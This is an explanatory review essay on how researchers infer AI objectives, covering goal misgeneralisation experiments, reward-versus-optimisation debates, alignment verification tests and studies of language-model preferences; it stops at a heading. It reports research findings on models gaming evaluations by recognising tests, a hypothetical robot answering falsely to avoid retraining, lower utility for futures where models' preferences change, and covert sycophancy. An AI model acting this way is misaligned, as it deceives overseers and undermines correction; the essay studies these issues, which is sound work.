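A high score shows that some function in the class predicts the agent's behaviour much better than chance, but not that the best-fitting function is the agent's own. In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent has to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. The researchers gave it a goal area of one to four squares and calculated the optimal policy for each size. As the area grew, the score for the true reward function fell, because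 more policies did well on it by accident. But the highest score for any function stayed high. The optimal policy heads for the nearest part of the goal area, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's behaviour better. An observer who chose the best-fitting function would conclude that the agent cared only about the nearest squares, though its policy was optimal for the whole area.

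The measure can also score a means higher than an end. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese only to relieve its hunger, and its movements affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, an agent scores at least as high for pursuing the intermediate result as for pursuing the final one. This helps an observer detect long-term goals early, since an agent pursuing a goal for next week will also seem to be pursuing an intermediate one for tomorrow. But the observer can't tell from the score alone which of the two the agent wants for its own sake.

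### Is goal-directedness objective?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind reveals an objective property of the system. In one example, a mouse is in a box with no cheese, so wandering at random does as well as any attempt to find cheese could. MEG gives the mouse a score of 0, but the paper points out that every other behaviour also scores 0, so all are equally goal-directed. This result makes sense if the score measures evidence, because nothing the mouse does in an empty box could show whether it wants cheese.

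Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, just something yellow, or cheese only if it can eat it now. An observer can always add another condition to the description, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both versions. Several interpretations may each predict well in their own context, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a system fits a modelling framework.

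Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside the system solves the problem. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to detect, from a language model's internal activity, whether its fine-tuning had used feedback on every token of an answer or on only one or ten tokens. They treat this difference as a rough sign of goal-directedness. The classifiers could still tell the models apart when the fine-tuning had used a different set of maths problems. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. This narrow test doesn't rule out identifying a goal from a network's activity, or by intervening in its workings. But Xu and Rivera's classifiers may have detected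 traces of how the models had been trained rather than goals.

A measure can be tested even though an observer has to choose the candidate utility functions. Once the observer has stated them, along with the environment and the variables, other people can calculate the same score, and the hypothesis can fail. For example, a choice between white cheese and a yellow sponge would show whether the mouse wants cheese or just something yellow. An observer can test any distinction that affects what the mouse does, but has to think of the distinction first. MacDermott and colleagues similarly say that MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a lack of goal-directedness.

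Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They doubt that many real settings qualify. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents, without first trying to define their goals.

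### When the objective is known

Dennett's stance attributes beliefs as well as goals, so an observer who is right about an agent's goal but doesn't know its beliefs can still make wrong predictions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how much can remain uncertain even under generous assumptions. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function and has unlimited data from training. They also assume that the agent always does what it believes is best and correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment.

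Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels, also called 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows who recovers under treatment 0 and treatment 1, in that order. Models A and B are two sets of beliefs the system might have about the second drug's effect.

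| Type | Blood pressure in training | Recovery in training | With second drug, model A | With second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share who recover | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Both models fit the training data perfectly. A system that believed model A would give treatment 1 to patients on the second drug, while one that believed model B would give them treatment 0. The two systems have the same goal and would behave identically in training.

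To rule out a treatment, the observer has to show that the system would prefer the other one under every model that fits the data. Types 1 and 4 already had blood pressure at level 1, so their results won't change. Together they give treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2, because only treatment 1 helps type 1. The other three types make up 0.6 of the patients, and the observer can't tell from training how they respond at level 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, all three recover only under treatment 0, and treatment 1's advantage becomes 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, all three recover only under treatment 1, and treatment 0's advantage is −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

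The observer could make a prediction if more of the training patients had resembled the new ones. Suppose that the proportion with blood pressure at level 0 was only 0.2, and that treatment 1 was ahead by 0.4 among the rest. Treatment 1's advantage would then be at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so a system that wanted patients to recover would not choose treatment 0. Data from several training environments can also narrow the bounds. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of behaviour in the original environment rules out any decision.

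More realistic assumptions make prediction harder. If the system's beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. The system may also have learned to pursue its own idea of health instead of the recorded recovery. If the two agree at least 90% of the time when a patient is recorded as recovered, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can't use the training data to predict which treatment the system will choose.

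## Does a trained agent pursue the reward it was trained on?

In the example of the two treatments, the observer knew what the system was trying to achieve. Developers usually don't know this about the agents they train. They know which reward function they used, but the agent may not pursue that reward, even if the reward function contains no mistakes and the agent did very well in training.

### What reward does during training

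In the standard setup, the agent doesn't see the reward when it chooses an action. The reward affects the agent only afterwards, when the training program uses it to adjust the agent's network. Turner bases his argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* on this mechanism.

Turner imagines a person training an AI to clear up litter. The person presses a button each time the AI puts something in the bin, and each press strengthens whatever produced the action, such as routines for recognising and grasping litter. Later the AI learns that the button causes these changes. It could now press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has given it habits of dealing with litter rather than a habit of seeking button presses. It could also foresee that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press buttons, which wouldn't get any litter into the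 bin.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. Some people expect training to produce such agents because mathematicians have proved that certain learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that these proofs don't apply to real-world agents, because they can't try everything. He argues that if the proofs did apply, people would sooner or later feel compelled to cross the world for a drug they had never taken.

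Others point out that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and they ended up caring about many other things.

Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust the agent's choices directly, without giving it a separate model of the world to plan with. He also expects very capable agents to care about reward to some extent, though not as their main aim.

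Several readers objected in the discussion below the essay. Paul Christiano argued that once an agent understands the world well, it will get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour seeking reward. He thought limited exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched the task perfectly. Steven Byrnes replied that reward and success usually go together early in training, so the agent may come to want either or both. An agent that already wants to complete the task may then avoid situations that would teach it to want reward instead. Byrnes still preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

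Lukas Finnveden suggested that whether an agent pursues its reward depends on how the reward and the task differ. If the two differ only when the agent seizes control of the reward, an agent that cares about the task can stay away from that situation. But if people rate the agent's answers, it can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer they will rate highest. This small advantage would be present throughout training, so the agent couldn't avoid it. Byrnes answered that a small advantage might not be enough, because other features of the training method could favour a different policy.

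### Learned optimisers

A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), commented that the paper already contained Turner's basic point. Training searches for network settings that bring high reward, and the resulting network may itself search for good plans, for instance by comparing several routes before it moves. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. The standard the network uses to compare plans may differ from the reward it was trained on. If every training run ended at a table with a blue cloth, the mug robot might have learned to compare routes by how quickly they lead to something blue.

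*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes pursuing the wrong objective from being a learned optimiser. An agent can pursue the wrong objective without comparing plans, by following a simple rule such as "keep moving right". A learned optimiser can also have the right objective but use bad means, as when a system built to make accurate predictions makes them come true. The paper therefore defines goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, as cases where an agent in a new environment earns little reward because it competently pursues something else. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent earns a high score on the specified reward.

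### Making the candidates conflict

We can test for goal misgeneralisation in four steps:

1. List the objectives that training left indistinguishable. An agent pursuing any one of them would have behaved in nearly the same way throughout training.
2. Build situations in which these objectives call for different actions.
3. Confirm that the agent is still competent there. Otherwise a low score may show only that it can't cope.
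4. Run the agent many times and count which objective its choices fit. Compare the result with how often it would reach the intended goal by accident.

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in experiments, and later tests follow their method. They used video games that generate a new level for every run, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same behaviour. The researchers then moved the coin. The table shows this experiment and three others.

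| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere in the level | Went to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Cheese in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| Yellow diagonal line, placed at random | Yellow gem and red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

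Langosco and colleagues measured competence in CoinRun by counting how often the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training. They also calculated how often an agent would bump into the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. The real agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin had a small influence on its behavior.

They also checked competence more formally, using Orseau and colleagues' calculation of whether an agent or a device better explains a path. On a small grid, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced a path that led reliably to where the goal used to be. It gave a probability of about 7% for a path that got stuck when the starting point changed.

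In the experiment with the line and the gem, the reward function doesn't determine which choice is right, because it rewarded yellow lines and the test contained none. The result would be a failure only if the designers had wanted lines rather than yellow things.

In the game with keys and chests, the agent needs a key to open a chest, but only the chests earn reward. Collecting every key was a good strategy when keys were scarce, but the agent still went out of its way to get them when they were plentiful and half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it held. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game to show how the choice of test levels matters. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them too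 early but still opens the chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours to collect keys, so a tester can distinguish it from an agent that values only chests.

### Refining the list

A test can only distinguish between objectives the tester has considered. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, since the coin had always been next to it. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, so "move right" fits its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

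The training method also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent will get from its current position. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. So two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

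The difference could also lie in the agent's beliefs, as in Bellot and colleagues' example. An agent that wanted coins, but expected them only at the right-hand end and didn't recognise one elsewhere, would also run past the coin. To separate the explanations, a tester would have to give the agent a chance to learn that coins can be elsewhere and then observe what it does.

More varied training helps. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. In the maze, however, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was so big that going to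 the exact corner no longer guaranteed a reward even in training.

### What ambiguous training can produce

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the coin experiment into a general statement. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if, in every training situation, the same policies are optimal under both. Their lemma has three conditions:

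- The training method may produce any agent that behaves optimally in training.
- The environment is ambiguous between the training objective and some other objective.
- In at least one new situation, every policy that is best for the other objective does very badly on the training objective.

The method may then produce an agent that competently pursues the other objective in the new situation. An agent that pursues that objective everywhere performs perfectly in training, so training performance would not rule out such an agent.

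The lemma shows that this *may* happen, but doesn't give a probability. It also assumes a method with no bias towards any particular optimal agent, and real methods have biases. The agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time was not picking at random between colour and shape. If we knew these biases, we could sometimes predict which objective an agent would learn from ambiguous training.

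Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an AI system trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer never makes a mistake on the training examples, the labels fit both "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say". The two objectives conflict only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where people most want help.

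Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes mistakes in training and the system can learn to predict them, every optimal system gives the engineer's answer, including the mistakes. This supports Finnveden's point about human ratings, but only for systems that optimise perfectly. Turner argues that real training doesn't produce such systems.

### Preferences left over from earlier training

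Language models go through several training stages, which may reward different things. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used small agents to study what happens to an earlier objective when a later stage rewards a different one.

Brown and Young's agents move around mazes of 8 by 8 squares. In the basic version, each training maze contains one object, such as a red cross. Reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while every other step subtracts 0.1. The run also ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object. Three colours and four shapes give 12 possible goals, and they trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy on a second goal, which was always red or black. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

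Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added a fourth colour and two more shapes that no agent had seen as a goal, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent did 100 runs with every pair, or 27,600 runs in all. The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices might have followed no pattern.

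The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted Bradley–Terry scores to three quarters of each agent's object pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure excludes near-ties and comes from a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with a worthless second object in the maze. About one prediction in ten was wrong, so a single score per object only approximates an agent's preferences.

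Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly favoured crosses over red objects, but one trained on red diamonds favoured red objects over diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' agent also favoured colour over shape, so the preference seems to depend on the objects and perhaps on the network.

An agent's preferences also depended on its earlier training. An agent that had first learned to seek crosses still valued them after a second stage without any. If the goals in both stages were red, the agent valued red more, and the new shape less, than it would have after the second stage alone. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

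### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young predict these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients, which simulates training using a few numbers instead of a whole network. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. In the simulation, training on a goal adjusts these values until the goal's total reaches a target. The goal's colour and shape share the increase in proportion to their fixed strengths, which represent how readily the network learns about each feature.

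Suppose the target is 4, crosses have a strength of 3, red and diamonds each have a strength of 1, and all the values start at 0. Training on a red cross adds 4, of which 1 goes to red and 3 to crosses. When a second stage then rewards red diamonds, they start with a value of 1 because they are red. Training adds the remaining 3, of which red and diamonds get 1.5 each.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
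|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

This small calculation reproduces all three effects. In the third row, crosses keep their value through the second stage, and red ends up with a higher value and diamonds with a lower one than after training on red diamonds alone. The order also matters. Given a green cross and a green diamond, the agent in the third row chooses the cross in 82% of the runs that reach either one, while the agent in the last row chooses the diamond in 62% of them.

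The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. If training runs long enough in the simulation, the value v of any object o after training on a goal g is

v_new(o) = v(o) + [1/τ − v(g)] × k(o, g) / k(g, g)

Here k measures how similarly the network treats two objects, and 1/τ is the target. The simulated training maximises the chance of reaching the goal plus τ times a bonus for unpredictability. The target is 1/τ because this sum stops rising when v(g) reaches that value.

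Brown and Young chose τ, the similarities and the starting value to fit the agents' choices. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which is also the colour of the walls. The ranking of crosses above red and red above diamonds matches the agents described above.

The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all the agents together, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. The table compares the model's errors with those of simpler versions. The last column shows each version's error in predicting two-stage agents after Brown and Young had fitted it only to one-stage agents.

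| Model | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Looking only at the last stage gives much worse predictions, so an agent's earlier training clearly matters. The order of the stages can reverse a particular preference, as it did in our example, but it explains little of the variation between agents, so ignoring it makes little difference overall. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices have a lower error, 0.092, so the model has room for improvement.

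I would be cautious about applying these results to language models. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training method and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. They trained each agent only once, though the large number of combinations partly makes up for that. The method also depends on knowing the relevant features in advance. The experimenters designed every goal in the mazes as a colour plus a shape, but nobody has a comparable list of what a language model might value. The experiment does show that the last reward function alone can be a poor guide to what an agent pursues, and that earlier stages can influence this in predictable ways.

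### A driving test for values

The experiments so far test what an agent pursues, but often a user needs to know only whether the agent's objective is good enough. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest test that would show this, and compare it to a driving test. They count a robot as aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function or, by a less strict definition, close to optimal.

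Suppose a robot can carry a full mug in three ways. It can rush, which takes 3 steps and spills coffee twice. It can walk carefully, which takes 5 steps and spills nothing. Or it can dawdle, which takes 7 steps and spills nothing. The user's reward is −1 per step and −3 per spill, so the three options score −9, −5 and −7. The robot has its own reward, *a* per step and *b* per spill, which the user doesn't know.

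The user asks whether the robot prefers walking carefully to rushing, and whether it prefers walking carefully to dawdling. A yes to the first question means that 5a is greater than 3a + 2b, so b is lower than a. A yes to the second means that 5a is greater than 7a, so a is negative. Any robot that truthfully says yes to both will walk carefully, whether its rewards are −1 and −3 or −1 and −1.5, so the user doesn't need to find out which it has. The preferences have to be strict, because a robot whose rewards are all 0 might walk carefully during a demonstration and rush the next day.

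Brown and colleagues prove that short tests of this kind exist for any robot that acts rationally on a weighted sum of features it shares with the human. The same test works for every such robot. The tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards or values in particular states, or its preferences between courses of action. Asking only which action the robot takes in each state can't verify exact alignment, because a robot that considers two actions equally good might happen to choose the right one each time the tester asks.

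Brown and colleagues show that two test environments are enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments, if the tester can design the test environments and observe the robot's policy in them. Two are enough because the tester only has to decide whether the robot's reward function is acceptable, which takes less information than working out what it is. They present this result as initial theory.

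The result depends heavily on assuming that the robot is rational, which lets the tester infer a reward function from a few answers and predict behaviour everywhere else. Brown and Young's maze agents wouldn't meet this assumption, since even the best scores failed to predict about a tenth of their choices. The tester also has to assume that the robot answers truthfully and behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. But a rational robot that wanted to avoid retraining would have a reason to give the answers the user wanted.

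The CoinRun agent saw only the game and could not know it was being tested, so Langosco and colleagues could assume it wasn't changing its behaviour for the test. Testers of the most capable systems can't be as confident. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model can recognise a test, putting two objectives in conflict may show only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

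## Do the choices of language models reveal stable objectives?

Brown and Young could put two objects in a maze and see which one their agent reached first. Researchers can describe two outcomes or two tasks to a language model and ask it to choose. If thousands of these choices are consistent with one another, a utility function may describe them. That consistency alone would not show whether the pattern holds when the options change, or whether it affects anything else the model does.

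### Choosing between described outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models, asked which state each model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each state. A model that always answers "A" therefore chooses each state 50% of the time, as if it were indifferent.

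They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and on each occasion its utility is a random draw from a bell curve with that average and spread. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls below z. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time. If both spreads are 0.5, the figure is 92%. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one can give a wide spread to an outcome that attracts erratic choices.

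The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger and more capable models. Preference cycles also became rarer, occurring in less than 1% of randomly drawn triples for the largest models. More capable models were more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. However, a forced choice can hide incomplete preferences, which no single score can represent.

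They also had models compare gambles as well as certain outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the utility of a coin toss between two prizes to be halfway between the utilities of the prizes. Utilities fitted to choices may not meet this requirement, because they mainly measure how reliably a model picks one option over another. In larger models, the fitted utilities of gambles came closer to the average the theorem requires. In another test, they asked each model open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

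Fitted utilities also give a way to measure trade-offs. For each good, such as lives saved in a certain country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose the utility of N lives in a country is a ln N + b, where a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second. Ten lives in the first country then have the same utility as one in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Changing the scale of the utilities doesn't affect this exchange rate, since it depends only on which numbers of lives have equal utility. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, though its answer may contradict this when someone asks directly whether it has such a preference.

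Mazeika and colleagues call the study and deliberate alteration of such utilities "utility engineering". They retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias, including in scenarios outside the training data. They also found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, but add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

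### Choosing a task and doing it

In most of these tests, nothing happened to the models after they answered "A" or "B". Wang and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which each of their 20 models had to start on the option it chose.

A model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (inventing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The choices usually ranged from 5 or 10 items to 80 or 160 items.

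Models might choose the short version only because they avoid long answers, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of output. Most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and the gap was wider in more capable models. The correlation between this gap and a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that do not reason. The second correlation could easily be due to chance with so few models (p = 0.10).

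Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. But their tedious tasks, unlike their creative ones, have right answers. A longer list of conversions offers more chances to make a mistake, so a model that tended to avoid errors might make the same choices. A tedious task without right answers would help separate the two explanations.

**Questions.** In the second experiment, each model chose between questions and answered the one it picked. There were 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write about whatever they chose, then had a language model write questions that would elicit similar texts. Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, while requests for ethical judgments and product recommendations scored badly for all 20 models. Only the leisure questions were written by a language model,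 so their wording, as well as their subjects, may have contributed to their high ranking.

The researchers also labelled a larger set of 514 questions on 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. A question scored 310 Elo points lower when the person asking was highly likely to find an honest answer unwelcome than when this was unlikely. If two questions were otherwise alike, a model would pick the one with the likely unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. Explicit obscenity lowered a question's score by 463 points, and a high risk of harm lowered it by 120.

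Wang and colleagues interpret the −310 as covert sycophancy, in which a model avoids an unwelcome truth instead of flattering the user. But the experiment measured which question the models chose, and a model that passes over a question may still answer it honestly when a user asks. The labels are also uncertain, because each model labelled the questions itself for this analysis and the 20 models agreed only moderately about which answers would be unwelcome.

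In the third experiment, models chose between work tasks from nine sectors of the economy and began the one they preferred. To save money, the researchers cut the models off after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), without warning them beforehand. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest, and real estate lowest. The models agreed less about sectors than about categories of question. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for categories of question.

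Models might recognise that they are being tested, which could affect the results of all three experiments. Wang and colleagues think this matters less here than in most safety tests, because it is hard to tell which answer a tester would want and the model has to do the task it picks.

### The first option or the better one

Many models favoured whichever option came first or second, regardless of what it was. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues added a constant α to the Bradley–Terry model. On the Elo scale,

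P(first option chosen) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + α)/400))

where d is the first option's score minus the second's. Suppose α is 200 and one task is 100 points better than another. The model picks the better task 85% of the time when it comes first, but only 36% of the time when it comes second. Because the order is random, the fit can separate the 100 points that belong to the task from the 200 that belong to its position.

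Llama 3.3 70B had the largest bias, with an α of 964 on the job tasks, which means odds of 257 to 1 that it would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks. Models that reason before they answer generally had much smaller biases.

The correction applies to the Elo scores but not to the count of cycles, which uses the original choices. A model that always picks the first option has no preferences between tasks. If it sees each pair once, in random order, its choices among any three tasks are effectively three coin tosses. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, so it produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

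Position bias affects the evidence that coherence rises with capability. On the Quora questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 among the remaining 14. On the job tasks, the same exclusion left 13 models, and the correlation was only −0.25 and no longer statistically significant. They prefer the results for all the models, since choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is a reasonable way to measure coherence, but a model can score better on it by becoming less sensitive to position, without any change in which tasks it favours.

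### Making one option better

A model can have few preference cycles without responding to what makes an outcome good. For example, a model that always chose whichever description came first alphabetically would have none. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested what happens to models' choices when one option gets better and the other stays the same.

They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven versions. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. Another language model checked the order of the versions, and 100 ladders passed. The researchers then compared every version on each ladder with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times, ten with the two statements in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model,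 each showing how often the model chose the ladder's version over one fixed statement, from version 1 (the worst) to version 7 (the best).

A curve passes if it never falls. One that runs 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90% passes, but it would fail if the 65% were 48%. The table shows the share of curves that passed for the models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
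|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence by this measure didn't rise with scale. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, passed the test on 60% of curves without reasoning. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model's choices more coherent, but they haven't tested this.

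The models could identify the better versions. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two versions from the same ladder, it chose the better one 99% of the time. Its choices became inconsistent only when it compared the versions with something else. Incomplete preferences, like those of a committee whose members disagree, wouldn't explain this. Even if the committee tosses a coin to settle every disagreement, it never chooses an option less often after an improvement that all its members welcome.

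The test counts even a dip of a few percentage points as a failure, although a smooth rising curve fitted most models' choices well. But it lets flat curves pass, so a model that rejected the ladder's statement all seven times would get full marks even if it had ignored the improvements. This leniency may partly explain why Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table. Its average curve was notably flat, and a separate statistical test found a clear trend in fewer of its curves than in any other model's.

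Flat curves may also explain some of the benefit of reasoning. GPT-5.4 passed more often with reasoning, but the share of its curves with a clear trend fell from 77.2% to 66.3%. By contrast, the untuned base version of GLM-4.5 passed on only 10.1% of curves, although 87.4% had a clear trend. Ajayi and colleagues computed its choices from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. These probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so almost any small fluctuation breaks the rule.

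Scores also varied by subject. Models with reasoning averaged 89% on life and species, 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. However, the final set contained only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, so a few unusual statements could easily have caused these differences.

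### Few cycles, many reversals

These results look as if they contradict the earlier finding that coherence rises with capability, but the two tests can give different answers about the same model. Suppose a model compares successive versions of A with a fixed outcome B:

| | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 chooses A over B | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| Model 2 chooses A over B | 60% | 45% | 90% |

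Both curves fail because they drop between versions 4 and 5. Model 1 still has no cycle, since it usually prefers every version of A to B. Model 2 prefers version 4 to B and B to version 5, so it has a cycle if it also prefers version 5 to version 4 in a direct comparison. Some failures on the ladders are therefore also cycles, but a count of cycles misses the others.

The cycle count also uses different options from the test by Ajayi and colleagues, which looked at small improvements. Mazeika and colleagues drew three outcomes at random from 500 on many subjects, and most such triples contain no two versions of the same thing. A model with strong preferences between unrelated outcomes will produce few cycles even if it handles small improvements badly.

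Each curve has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them. If the steps were independent, a 14% chance of a fall at each would reduce the pass rate to about 41%, GPT-5.4's score without reasoning. A model can therefore get most steps right and still fail most of its curves.

The studies also differ in their evidence on scale. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and Wang and colleagues tested 20, covering a wide range of abilities. Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, six of them from the GPT-5.4 family. That sample is enough to show that a larger model isn't always more coherent on the ladders, but not to establish how coherence on them generally changes with scale.

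The ladders also give reason to doubt exchange rates. Fitting a smooth curve to the utility of N lives assumes that the model reliably prefers more lives to fewer when it compares them with something else. If its choices sometimes reverse as N grows, the curve averages over the reversals, and the exchange rate may not predict the model's choice between two particular numbers.

### Preferred outcomes and better work

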